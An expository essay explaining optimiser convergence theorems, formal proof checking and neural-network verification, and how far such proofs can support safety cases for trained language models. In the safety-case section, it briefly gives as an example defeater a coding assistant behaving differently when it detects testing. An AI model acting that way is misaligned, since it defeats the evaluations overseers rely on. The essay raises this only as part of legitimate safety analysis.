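# What proofs about idealised optimisers tell us about trained neural networks

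## Background: training, optimiser theorems, proof checking and safety cases

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. The optimiser is the rule that determines each step. Mathematicians have studied such rules since the early 1950s and have proved many convergence theorems, which show that under stated conditions an optimiser approaches a minimum of the loss, or at least a point where the loss is level, at a known rate. People and AI systems now write some proofs of these theorems in a form that a computer can check line by line.

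The theorems concern an idealised optimiser, meaning an update rule applied in exact arithmetic to a loss with convenient mathematical properties. Large language models are trained on losses that lack some of those properties, often using a different update rule, and with rounded arithmetic. How far a theorem can support a claim about such a model, in particular a claim that the model is safe, depends on the steps that connect the theorem to the trained model.

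### Weights, loss and the training step

The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, averaged over a body of text. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one given a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. The average over the training data is the empirical risk. Developers would like to lower the expected risk, which is the average over everything the same source might produce. In *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, Weissmann (2026) distinguishes three questions: whether any setting of the weights can perform the task, whether training finds a good setting, and whether a setting that fits the training data also does well on new data. Convergence theorems concern the second question.

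The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per weight. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little and the others stayed put. Gradient descent moves every weight against its slope:

w ← w − η ∇F(w)

Here w stands for the weights, F for the loss, ∇F for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which scales the step. Take a single weight and the loss F(w) = (w − 3)², which has its minimum at 3. If w starts at 0 and η = 0.1, the first step moves it to 0.6, and every step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. With η = 1.1, each step overshoots 3 and ends 20 per cent further from it than it began. Only the first run converges, although both use the same loss and update rule, which is why convergence theorems include a condition on the learning rate.

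An exact gradient would take a pass through the whole data set at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small random sample instead and uses the gradient on that sample, g:

w ← w − η g

The estimate is noisy but unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible draws equals the true gradient. Weissmann builds the convergence theory on this property, which he gets by assuming that each draw is independent of the earlier ones. If every sample is drawn fresh from the data distribution, SGD is optimising the expected risk. If the samples come from a fixed data set, it is optimising the empirical risk, and a theorem about that run covers only performance on that data set.

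A training step, then, consists of drawing a sample, computing the loss and its gradient, and applying the optimiser's rule. The rule need not be SGD. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced an adaptive optimiser that keeps two running averages for each weight, m for recent gradients and v for their squares:

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the full rule also corrects both averages for having started at zero. If the gradients of two weights hold steady at 100 and 0.01, SGD moves the first weight ten thousand times as far as the second. Adam moves both by about η, because it divides each gradient by that gradient's typical size. Kingma and Ba also gave a bound on Adam's regret for convex losses. Regret is a learner's total loss over a sequence of decisions minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

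The variant AdamW changes how the weights shrink. Developers often pull all weights slightly towards zero during training, a practice called weight decay, to discourage overfitting. With plain SGD, a penalty on large weights inside the loss has the same effect. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the equivalence fails for Adam, which divides the penalty's gradient by √v along with everything else. They therefore took the shrinking out of the gradient step:

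w ← (1 − ηλ) w − η m / (√v + ε)

where λ sets the strength of the decay. AdamW has become the default for training transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, according to Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*. That makes it the rule a theorem would have to be about, if the theorem were to describe common practice directly.

### The shape of a loss

Four terms describe the shapes that appear in the assumptions or conclusions of theorems. Each can be understood on a curve that plots the loss against a single weight.

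A curve is convex if it lies on or above each of its tangents. A bowl is convex, and so is a trough with a flat bottom. At a local minimum of a convex curve, the tangent is horizontal and the rest of the curve lies on or above it, so every local minimum is a global one. We can therefore learn something about the whole curve from its slope at one point, and Zhao gives this as the main reason convex problems are tractable.

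A loss is strongly convex if its curvature is at least some fixed positive number μ everywhere. The curve (w − 3)² is strongly convex, with μ = 2. The curve w⁴ is convex and has a single minimum at 0, but its curvature there is zero, so it is not strongly convex. A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum, and its slope cannot approach zero while the weight is still far from that minimum.

A function is smooth, in the sense used here, if its gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance moved. For (w − 3)² the constant is 2. The V-shaped curve |w| is not smooth, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at the corner. The function w⁴ is not smooth over the whole line either, because the rate at which its slope changes grows without limit. Smoothness lets us set a bound on the learning rate that rules out the overshooting described above.

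A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. It can be a minimum, a maximum, or neither, as at w = 0 on the curve w³, which is lower to the left and higher to the right. For a convex function, every stationary point is a global minimum.

A neural network's loss can be non-convex even with only two weights. Consider a network with one weight in each of two layers, which multiplies its input by a and then by b, and suppose the correct output for the input 1 is 1. The squared error, (ab − 1)², is zero at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1. If the loss were convex, the point halfway between these two minima would also be a minimum. But at that point, a = b = 0, the loss is 1. Both slopes are zero there, so it is a stationary point with a high loss.

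### What a theorem is, and what a proof assistant checks

A convergence theorem states what an optimiser will do if certain hypotheses hold. For example, a standard theorem states that if the loss is smooth with constant L and strongly convex with constant μ, and the learning rate is 1/L, then each step of gradient descent multiplies the gap between the current loss and its minimum by at most 1 − μ/L. If any of these hypotheses fails, the theorem does not imply that training will succeed or that it will fail. Networks often train well even when their losses are far from convex, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

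Experiments alone cannot fill this gap. *Optimization Theory*, part of the manual for the Lean neural-network library TorchLean, warns against reading a falling loss curve as a proof that the update rule converges. The curve is evidence that the optimiser is doing something useful on this run so far, but convexity, smoothness and the safe range of learning rates depend on the loss at points the run may never have visited.

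Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks formally written proofs. The user writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in Lean's language, and a core component called the kernel checks each step to confirm that the statement follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in use. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The kernel checks only the proof's validity, so human readers have to judge what the statement means. As the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out, anyone can write down a complicated formula, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it without having proved anything about the Riemann hypothesis.

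Computer checking removes the risk of a faulty inference between a theorem's hypotheses and its conclusion, but it does not test whether the hypotheses hold in the world. A proof that begins "let F be a strongly convex function" passes or fails on its logic, whatever the loss of any actual network looks like. Faulty inference is a real risk, but it is seldom the largest one when optimiser theorems are applied to trained networks.

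### Three things called verification

Researchers use the word "verification" for three activities with different objects, and a result in one can easily pass for a result in another.

The proofs described so far, and from here on, are about training algorithms. Each proof concerns an update rule, and its conclusions hold for every loss that meets its hypotheses.

Neural network verification, by contrast, proves a property of one trained network's inputs and outputs, regardless of how the network was trained. For instance, it might prove that changing each pixel of a given image by at most 1/255 never alters the label. The field holds a yearly competition. Each problem specifies a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit, and a tool earns points for a proof or a counterexample. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP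 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe benchmarks including a collision-detection network with 13,000 weights and an image classifier with 138 million, the largest of the set. Another benchmark consists of two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights each, which its designers made shallow and narrow to keep the problem tractable.

Cryptography can help check that a training run happened as declared. A zero-knowledge proof can assure an outsider that a company trained a model on the data and with the procedure it declared, without revealing the data or the weights. The proof shows that each update ran on data and weights to which the company had committed in advance. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning took two to four minutes on models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand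 times as long as the step itself. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a faster system that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. It records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a few randomly chosen steps, which slowed the training of a 2-billion-weight model by a factor of at most 1.19.

Such a certificate establishes that the declared rule ran, but not that the rule converges. It would be just as valid for the run with η = 1.1 above, which moves away from the minimum at every step.

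*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the trainer commits to a finished set of weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves what loss the model attains on it. The proof does not depend on the optimiser. For someone who only wants to know that the loss is low, this is more direct than any theorem about training. Unlike a measured loss, a convergence theorem can offer a guarantee before the run and a bound on how much better other weights could have done.

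### Safety cases

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses this standard definition from safety engineering. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and spread to other industries where failures can kill people. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their frameworks for advanced AI.

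The claim in a safety case is what the case asserts, for example that a coding assistant will not plant vulnerabilities in its users' software. Evidence, such as test results, supports the claim, and the argument explains why it does, for example by showing why the tests resemble real use. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI case for attaching evidence directly to a claim about cyberattacks, with no argument in between. They also object that AI developers tend to argue from the absence of bad behaviour in tests at release, whereas an aircraft engineer would argue from decisions made throughout design and development. On that view, a theorem about training is appealing because it would give a reason for confidence based on how the system was made.

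A defeater is a specific reason why a claim in the case might be false. For instance, the coding assistant might behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. An unresolved defeater marks a place where the case needs more evidence or argument, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), but it does not invalidate the case.

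### From theorem to safety claim

Suppose a developer trains a language model with AdamW and cites a convergence theorem in the model's safety case; one published safety case, for models trained by debate, relies on training convergence. The theorem is then an imported result, proved in one setting and used to support a claim in another. A chain of six links connects the proof to the claim, and each link has its own defeaters.

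1. The theorem, proved for an idealised optimiser. Its exact conclusion matters: a bound on the average loss over a run is weaker than a bound on the loss at the final step, and the final weights are usually the ones a developer releases.
2. The formal statement in the proof assistant. It has to be a faithful formalisation, with no added assumption and no weakened conclusion.
3. The assumptions about the loss. Someone has to show, by argument or by measurement, that they hold for this network, at least in the region that training passes through.
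4. The program that ran. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, warn that a proof can concern one mathematical object while the deployed system executes another, with rounding among the causes. TorchLean's developers sketch a future theorem that would join three results: the code computes the true gradient, the rounded update stays close to the ideal one, and the ideal update converges.
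5. The behaviour of the trained model. A low average loss is compatible with many different responses to any particular input, including inputs unlike the training data.
6. The safety claim, which concerns harm in a particular setting and so depends on the model's users and safeguards as well as on its behaviour.

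## What the convex theorems prove

Many convergence proofs for convex losses start by expanding the squared distance between the weights and a minimum after one step of the optimiser. If the loss is strongly convex and smooth and the gradients are exact, this calculation shows that the distance shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step. If the loss is only convex and the gradients are noisy but bounded, it gives a weaker result about the average of all the weights visited during the run.

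### Gradient descent with exact gradients

Write ‖u‖ for the length of a list of numbers u, and u·v for the dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Let g(w) be the gradient of the loss at w. The contraction theorem assumes two things about g, for every pair of weight settings x and y:

(g(x) − g(y))·(x − y) ≥ μ‖x − y‖²

‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

The first condition is strong monotonicity with parameter μ. With a single weight, it means that the slope of the loss rises by at least μ for every unit the weight increases. Every strongly convex loss satisfies it, because the loss at y is at least μ‖x − y‖²/2 above the tangent at x, and the loss at x is at least that far above the tangent at y. Adding these two inequalities cancels the losses and leaves the condition on the gradients. The second condition, that g is L-Lipschitz, is also called smoothness.

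Now take one gradient step from x and one from y, and call the results x′ and y′. Expanding the square gives

‖x′ − y′‖² = ‖x − y‖² − 2η (g(x) − g(y))·(x − y) + η²‖g(x) − g(y)‖²

So far this is algebra and uses no hypothesis. The middle term brings the two points together, and the last term is the cost of taking a step of finite size. Strong monotonicity makes the middle term at least 2ημ‖x − y‖², and the Lipschitz condition keeps the last one to at most η²L²‖x − y‖². Hence

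‖x′ − y′‖² ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²L²) ‖x − y‖²

A third hypothesis limits the learning rate η. The factor in brackets is below 1 only if η lies between 0 and 2μ/L², and it is smallest at η = μ/L², as *From Contraction Theory to Fixed Point Algorithms on Riemannian and Non-Euclidean Spaces* (2021) notes.

To apply this to training, let y be the minimum, w\*. The gradient there is zero, so a step leaves w\* unchanged, and each step from x multiplies the squared distance to w\* by at most the factor. A contraction is a map that brings every pair of points closer by at least a fixed proportion. *Unified Analysis of Decentralized Gradient Descent* (Larsson and Michelusi, 2025) relies on Banach's fixed point theorem, by which every contraction leaves exactly one point unchanged. TorchLean contains a formal version of the contraction theorem, with the same conditions.

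Suppose μ = 1, L = 10 and η = 0.01. The factor is 1 − 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.99, so each step removes at least one per cent of the squared distance. Shrinking it a millionfold takes at most 1,375 steps. This theorem gives its strongest guarantee when η = μ/L², which is 0.01 here.

### A true bound can be loose

For the same class of losses, Weissmann proves that gradient descent with η = 2/(μ + L) multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most (L − μ)/(L + μ) at each step. With μ = 1 and L = 10, the learning rate is about 0.18 and the distance shrinks to at most 9/11 of its previous value, so the squared distance falls at least a millionfold in 35 steps. At that learning rate, the contraction theorem guarantees only that the squared distance grows by a factor of at most 3.94 per step, which is too weak to show convergence.

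Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, show that for any learning rate up to 1/L, each step multiplies the squared distance to the minimiser by at most 1 − ημ, which is 0.9 when η = 0.1 and μ = 1. One of their two proofs first gives 0.81, then loosens it to 0.9 to match the simpler statement. *Scaled Relative Graph* (2019), a geometric treatment of such proofs, gives the exact worst case for any fixed learning rate, in which each step multiplies the distance by the larger of |1 − ημ| and |1 − ηL|.

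| Bound | Learning rate | Factor on squared distance | Steps for a millionfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction theorem | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1,375 |
| *Scaled Relative Graph* | 0.01 | 0.98 | 688 |
| Garrigos and Gower | 0.1 | 0.90 | 132 |
| Weissmann | 0.18 | 0.67 | 35 |

All four bounds are correct and hold for the same losses. The first two rows have the same learning rate, so the factor of two between them is slack in the proof. The remaining factor of about twenty comes from the learning rate. The contraction theorem gives a tiny learning rate because its proof does not establish that larger steps are safe.

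The slack arises because the contraction proof assumes both the least possible progress in the middle term and the largest possible gradient in the last term. For a convex loss, these two worst cases do not occur together. For example, F(a, b) = (a² + 10b²)/2 has curvature 1 along a and 10 along b, so the progress and the gradient are both small along a and both large along b.

The proof of the sharper rate builds this in through a single inequality, which holds for gradients of smooth, strongly convex losses:

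(g(x) − g(y))·(x − y) ≥ (μL/(μ + L)) ‖x − y‖² + (1/(μ + L)) ‖g(x) − g(y)‖²

A large difference between gradients now counts towards progress. After substitution into the expanded square, the remaining gradient term has coefficient η(η − 2/(μ + L)). This is zero or negative when η is at most 2/(μ + L), so the proof can drop the term.

The contraction theorem cannot use this inequality because its hypotheses don't require g to be a gradient. A map that pulls weakly towards the centre while pushing strongly sideways, like water circling a drain, can satisfy both conditions. With μ = 1, L = 10 and η = 0.01, each step with such a map multiplies the squared distance to the centre by exactly 0.99, and *Scaled Relative Graph* proves that this factor is the best possible for maps of this general kind. No loss has a gradient like that, because the loss would have to fall all the way around a circle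 and still return to its starting value. The theorem is loose for training because it also has to hold for maps that are not gradients.

No single fixed learning rate can improve on the figure of 35 steps. On the two-weight loss above, each step multiplies a by 1 − η and b by 1 − 10η. At η = 2/11 these factors are 9/11 and −9/11, so the bound holds with equality. A larger learning rate would shrink a faster but b more slowly. Varying the rate on a preset schedule can reduce the number of steps. A fixed rate needs a number of steps roughly proportional to L/μ, and *Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent* (2026) proves that no preset schedule can improve on roughly the 0.79th power of L/μ, apart from a constant factor.

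A convergence bound gives the maximum number of steps a run will need, but not how many fewer it may take. Ranking two optimisers by their proved step counts could easily give the wrong order, because each count also depends on how loose the bound is.

### SGD with bounded gradients

SGD uses noisy estimates of the gradient, and the noise changes the conclusion even when the loss is strongly convex. Larsson and Michelusi extend the contraction theorem to noisy steps. Suppose the error in each gradient averages zero and has a mean square of 1. In the two-weight example with η = 2/11, the mean squared distance to the minimum settles at 0.1 instead of going to zero. With η = 0.01, it settles at 0.005 or less but takes about twenty times as long.

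Their theorem also limits how fast the noise may grow with the weights, and they show why this limit is necessary. Suppose that each step replaces a single weight w with w/2 plus noise whose typical size is 1 + 0.87|w|. The weight would go to zero without the noise, but with it the mean square of the weight rises by at least 1 at every step.

The best-known bound for SGD drops strong convexity and smoothness altogether. It assumes that the loss F is convex and has a minimum w\* at distance D from the starting weights, that each sampled gradient is unbiased, and that its mean square is at most G² wherever the run might go. Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, give a short derivation, which starts from the same expanded square:

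‖wₜ₊₁ − w\*‖² = ‖wₜ − w\*‖² − 2η gₜ·(wₜ − w\*) + η²‖gₜ‖²

Now average over the random draw. Because the sampled gradient gₜ is unbiased, the true gradient can take its place in the middle term. Convexity then makes the dot product of that gradient with wₜ − w\* at least F(wₜ) − F(w\*), the current gap in loss: the tangent at wₜ, followed back to w\*, lies on or below the curve. The bound on the gradients limits the last term to η²G². In expectation (E, the average over all possible draws),

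E‖wₜ₊₁ − w\*‖² ≤ E‖wₜ − w\*‖² − 2η E[F(wₜ) − F(w\*)] + η²G²

Add up these inequalities over T steps. Each distance appears once on the left and once on the right, so they all cancel except the first, D², and the last, which is not negative and can go. That leaves

2η × (sum of the T expected gaps) ≤ D² + Tη²G²

The sum of the gaps is the run's expected regret against w\*. Dividing by 2ηT bounds the average gap. One more use of convexity turns the average of the losses into a loss at a definite place: the loss at the average of the weights, w̄, is at most the average of the losses. The result is

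E[F(w̄)] − F(w\*) ≤ D²/(2Tη) + ηG²/2

That last step can fail for non-convex losses. With the two-layer network's loss (ab − 1)², for example, averaging two perfect settings of the weights can produce a bad one.

Increasing the learning rate η shrinks the first term, which measures how much of the initial distance remains to be covered, but enlarges the second, which measures the effect of noise and overshooting. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at η = D/(G√T), where the bound is DG/√T.

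With D = 10, G = 1 and T = 10,000, the best learning rate is 0.1. Each term equals 0.05, so the expected gap is at most 0.1. The hypotheses alone guarantee that the starting gap is at most DG = 10, so ten thousand steps improve the guarantee a hundredfold. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps, and a guarantee of 0.001 would need 100 million. A learning rate ten times too large or too small raises the bound from 0.1 to 0.505.

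A small example shows the effect of the second term. Let F(w) = |w|, which has slopes of −1 and 1 and so G = 1, and start at w = 10.05 with η = 0.1 and no noise. After 100 steps the weight reaches 0.05. It then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 indefinitely, so the loss stays at 0.05, which equals ηG²/2. The average of the weights, however, slowly approaches zero because the alternating values cancel.

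### What each conclusion is about

The two theorems differ in what they measure, at which weights, and how firmly.

| | Contraction theorem | SGD bound |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Strongly convex and smooth | Convex |
| Gradient | Exact | Unbiased, with mean square at most G² |
| Conclusion concerns | Distance to the minimum | Loss above the minimum |
| Weights concerned | The final ones | The average over the run |
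| Strength | Holds for every run | Holds on average over runs |

If the loss is L-smooth, weights close to the minimum have a low loss, because the gap in loss is at most L/2 times the squared distance. With L = 10, a squared distance of 0.01 puts the loss within 0.05 of its minimum. Inferring that weights are close to the minimum because their loss is low requires strong convexity. On the curve w⁴, a weight of 0.1 has a loss of 0.0001, and in a trough with a flat bottom, two runs can both reach the lowest loss with weights that are far apart. The SGD bound therefore does not determine which model training produces when the loss is convex but not strongly convex.

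The bound applies to a running average of the weights and does not transfer to the final weights, which a developer may release instead. Keeping the average requires storing only one extra copy of the weights. Other theorems cover the final step, and Bu and colleagues use one whose bound depends on the learning-rate schedule.

The theorem also bounds only the expected gap, which is an average over many hypothetical runs, each with its own random samples, whereas a developer usually trains a large model once. Since the gap cannot be negative, an expected gap of at most 0.1 means that a single run has at most a 10% chance of ending with a gap of 1 or more. The theorem guarantees nothing stronger about a single run without further assumptions about the noise.

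### Constants that nobody has in advance

You can get numbers from either theorem only if you already know its constants. D is the distance from the starting weights to a minimum, so calculating it exactly requires knowing where the minimum is, which is what training is supposed to find. G is an upper bound on the size of the sampled gradients everywhere the run might go. L and μ are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss over all settings of the weights. The theorems need an upper bound on L and a lower bound on μ, but measuring curvature at the points a run visits can only show that L is at least some value or that μ is at most some value.

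In simple problems, the constants can be computed. For linear regression, μ and L are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of a matrix built from the training inputs. But as Garrigos and Gower point out, μ is positive only if no two settings of the weights make identical predictions on the training data. A regression with more weights than examples never meets that condition. Adding the penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² to a convex loss makes it strongly convex with constant μ, but also moves the minimum.

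Bu and colleagues say they do not know D, G or the minimum loss for deep networks. D and G depend on the architecture and the data and are hard to derive, so Bu and colleagues estimate such quantities from training runs. This may give good predictions, but it does not give a guarantee before the run, because the constants are estimated from the run itself.

Underestimating L does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose a developer believes that L is 10 and sets η = 2/11, but the curvature along b is really 20. Each step then multiplies b by about −2.6, and training diverges. Overestimating L only makes training slower than necessary. A cautious developer will therefore tend to choose small learning rates, which the contraction theorem also favours.

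The assumptions of the two theorems can hold together only on a bounded region. Under strong convexity, the gradient at distance r from the minimum has length at least μr, so no finite G can bound it over the whole space of weights. One way to stay in a bounded region is to pull the weights back into a ball after every step that leaves it. Garrigos and Gower analyse a variant of SGD that does this, but their theorem assumes that the ball contains a minimum, so we also need to know beforehand how large a radius is enough.

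Neither theorem covers performance on new data. When the samples come from a fixed training set, F is the empirical risk, so the conclusions apply only to the average loss on that set.

Both proofs treat F only as a function from lists of numbers to a number, so they would still hold if F measured the error of a straight-line fit or the cost of heating a building. They therefore establish nothing about how a trained model behaves, even in the best case, where the weights provably approach a unique w\*.

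## What can be proved when the loss is not convex

The loss f(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + 0.1x has a single weight, x, and two valleys. The right-hand valley has its minimum near x = 0.946, where the loss is about −0.153. The left-hand valley is deeper, with a minimum of about −0.352 near x = −1.047. A low hump near x = 0.101 separates them. If gradient descent starts at x = 1.5 with a learning rate of 0.1, it moves down the right-hand valley and stops near 0.946 because the slope there is zero. The slopes it uses along the way would be the same if the left-hand valley did not exist.

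A much larger learning rate happens to do better from this starting point. At 0.8, the first step crosses the hump, from 1.5 to −0.08, and the run then settles at the global minimum. But at the same learning rate, a run that starts at −1.6, already in the deeper valley, moves to the shallower one. The standard theorems do not cover steps of that size. For small steps, a theorem that assumes only smoothness can guarantee that the gradient becomes small, but not that the run reaches a global minimum.

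### What smoothness guarantees

Let F be a smooth loss with constant L, and let g be its gradient at w. If the gradient stayed equal to g all the way from w to w + d, the loss would change by g·d. Smoothness allows the gradient to drift by at most L times the distance covered, which adds at most L‖d‖²/2 by the end of the move:

F(w + d) ≤ F(w) + g·d + L‖d‖²/2

This is the descent lemma. A gradient step has d = −ηg, so

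F(w − ηg) ≤ F(w) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖g‖²

The loss therefore falls at every step if η is below 2/L and the gradient is not zero. With η = 1/L, it falls by at least ‖g‖²/(2L).

Now add up the falls over T steps. Together they cannot exceed F₀ − F\*, the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss, and they come to at least T times the smallest of them. Hence

smallest ‖g‖² in T steps ≤ 2L(F₀ − F\*)/T

In *Nonconvex Optimization and Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Babyak, Buck and colleagues (2025) use the same sum to show that the gradient goes to zero if the run continues forever.

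Suppose the loss starts 8 above its lowest possible value and training takes 100,000 steps. If L is 1,000, the smallest squared gradient is at most 0.16. If L is 1,000,000, the bound is 160, and lowering it to 0.16 would take 100 million steps. The strength of the guarantee depends on L, which researchers can only estimate along the path of a run. The bound also applies only to the step with the smallest gradient, which may not be the last, and finding that step would require computing the full gradient at every step.

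Noise weakens the result further. Suppose SGD's gradient errors average zero and have a mean square of at most σ². For η up to 1/L, the same argument bounds the expected squared gradient, averaged over the run, by 2(F₀ − F\*)/(ηT) + Lησ². As with the convex bound for SGD, the best learning rate balances the two terms. With L = 1,000, σ² = 1 and the other numbers as before, the best learning rate is 0.0004 and the bound is 0.8.

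A low loss implies a small gradient, since taking T = 1 in the bound for exact gradients gives ‖g‖² ≤ 2L(F − F\*) at any point. But the gradient can also be small where the loss is high. In the double well, it is zero at 0.946, where the loss is 0.2 above its minimum, and at the top of the hump, where the loss is 0.36 above. Babyak and colleagues note that their convergence results do not distinguish global minima from local ones or from saddle points, which are stationary points where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. In their simple examples, SGD has a positive probability of getting trapped at a local minimum.

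### Simple networks that break the hypotheses

Even this modest guarantee assumes that the same L and the same limit on the noise hold for all settings of the weights. The two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)² violates the condition on L, because the loss has curvature 2b² along a, which grows without limit as b grows.

Patel, Zhang and Tian (2022), in *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that both assumptions fail for a chain of four weights that sorts inputs into two classes, and for a small recurrent network. Both examples include a penalty on large weights, so weight decay, the usual remedy, does not make the assumptions hold. The assumptions also fail for Poisson regression, a standard model for count data that has a convex loss. Patel and colleagues knew of no earlier global analysis of SGD that covered these three cases.

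Patel and colleagues' theorem does cover them, because it only needs the gradient to be well behaved on each bounded region. With so weak an assumption, it proves only that if the learning rate shrinks suitably, SGD either converges to a stationary point or diverges, with probability one. It gives no convergence rate, and they explain that none is possible at this level of generality, since for any proposed rate someone could construct a loss, a noise distribution and a starting point that violate it.

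The usual assumptions hold if the weights stay in a bounded region. Babyak and colleagues show that, on such a region, a twice-differentiable loss has a finite L and SGD's noise has a finite variance. But a developer still has to prove that the weights stay there during the run, and L may be very large if the region is large.

### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality

Smoothness limits how large the gradient can be at a given loss. To get back to a global guarantee, we can assume a limit in the other direction:

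‖g‖² ≥ 2μ(F(w) − F\*) for every w, with some fixed μ > 0

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, ½‖g‖² ≥ μ(F(w) − F\*), where g is the gradient at w and F\* is the minimum loss, rules out stationary points with a high loss, because a zero gradient forces F(w) to equal F\*. It also gives a convergence rate. If the gradient is L-Lipschitz, the descent lemma shows that each gradient step with η = 1/L lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2L), which is at least μ/L times the remaining gap F(w) − F\*. Each step therefore multiplies the gap by at most 1 − μ/L. Gradient descent has the same guarantee on strongly convex losses.

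Polyak published the argument in 1963. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) revived it by showing that the inequality is weaker than the main alternatives to strong convexity. The inequality holds for some non-convex losses, such as x² + 3sin²x, for which μ = 1/32. It also holds for linear regression with more weights than examples, which is never strongly convex, as Garrigos and Gower note. The inequality does not determine which minimum the run reaches. Even a constant function satisfies it, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out.

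*Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization* (Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani, 2022) proves that gradient descent on a smooth loss shrinks the gap between the loss and its minimum by a fixed proportion per step only if the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality holds.

Neural network losses do not satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality globally. The double well has a stationary point where the loss is 0.2 above its minimum, so no positive μ works, and the two-weight network also fails at a = b = 0. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) accept this objection in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, a retrospective written ten years later, and list others. They know of no simple test for the inequality. The sum of two functions that satisfy it may not satisfy it, which is a problem because a training loss is a sum over examples. And μ can be so small that,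 for any realistic number of steps, the guarantee is worse than the ordinary one for convex losses.

Researchers have therefore looked for versions that hold only near the starting weights. An and Lu (2023), in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent under a local Łojasiewicz condition*, build on a condition due to Chatterjee for losses that are never negative. Take a ball of radius r around the starting weights, and let α be the smallest value of ‖g‖²/F in it, leaving out points where F is zero. The condition is

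4F₀ < r²α

This condition ensures that the run reaches zero loss before it can leave the ball. In the limit of very small steps, the square root of the loss falls by at least √α/2 for every unit of distance the weights travel. The weights can therefore travel at most 2√(F₀/α), which is less than r under the condition. If we shift the double well so that its lowest loss is zero, a start at −1.4 meets the condition with r = 0.6, but a start at 1.5 does not meet it for any r.

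An and Lu extend the result to SGD under stronger assumptions. The initial loss must be small enough, the loss must stay away from zero near the edge of the ball, and the gradient noise must vanish as the loss does. The weights then stay in the ball with high probability, and the loss goes to zero. If the noise is only bounded, SGD can fail to converge. The networks that Chatterjee showed to meet the condition have at least as many input dimensions as training examples. A language model cannot meet it on ordinary text, because the same opening words have different continuations and so no setting of the weights brings the loss to zero.

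### Networks so wide that the weights barely move

For very wide networks, mathematicians can prove that a local Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality holds instead of assuming it. Let u be the list of a network's outputs on its n training examples, y the list of correct outputs, and F = ‖u − y‖²/2 the loss. F is convex as a function of u, though not as a function of the weights. If the weights follow the gradient in very small steps, the outputs change at the rate

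du/dt = −H(u − y)

where H is an n × n matrix. Its entry for examples i and j is the dot product of the gradients of their two outputs with respect to the weights, so it measures how far correcting one answer also moves the other. If the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above some λ > 0, the error shrinks exponentially. This is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality again, with μ = λ, because ‖g‖² equals (u − y)·H(u − y).

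The difficulty is that H depends on the weights, so it changes during training. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) named the function that produces H and proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. As a network gets wider, each hidden unit needs to change less to produce the same change in the output.

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, gave a version for finite width. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. H then depends only on which units are active on which examples. If every unit's weights stay close to their random starting values, few units switch on or off and H hardly changes. As long as H hardly changes, the error shrinks so fast that the weights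 never travel far. Du and colleagues conclude that gradient descent reaches zero training loss with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that no two inputs are parallel and that the number of hidden units is of order

n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³)

where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of H in the infinitely wide network. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.1, n⁶/δ³ is already 10²¹, and dividing by λ₀⁴ multiplies it by at least 16.

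Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended such guarantees to SGD and to networks with many layers, including convolutional ones. Their proof requires a width polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and the inverse of the smallest distance between two inputs. They acknowledge that the polynomials are large and might not apply directly in practice. Later work has reduced the required width in some settings to roughly the square of the number of examples, which is still about a trillion units for a million examples.

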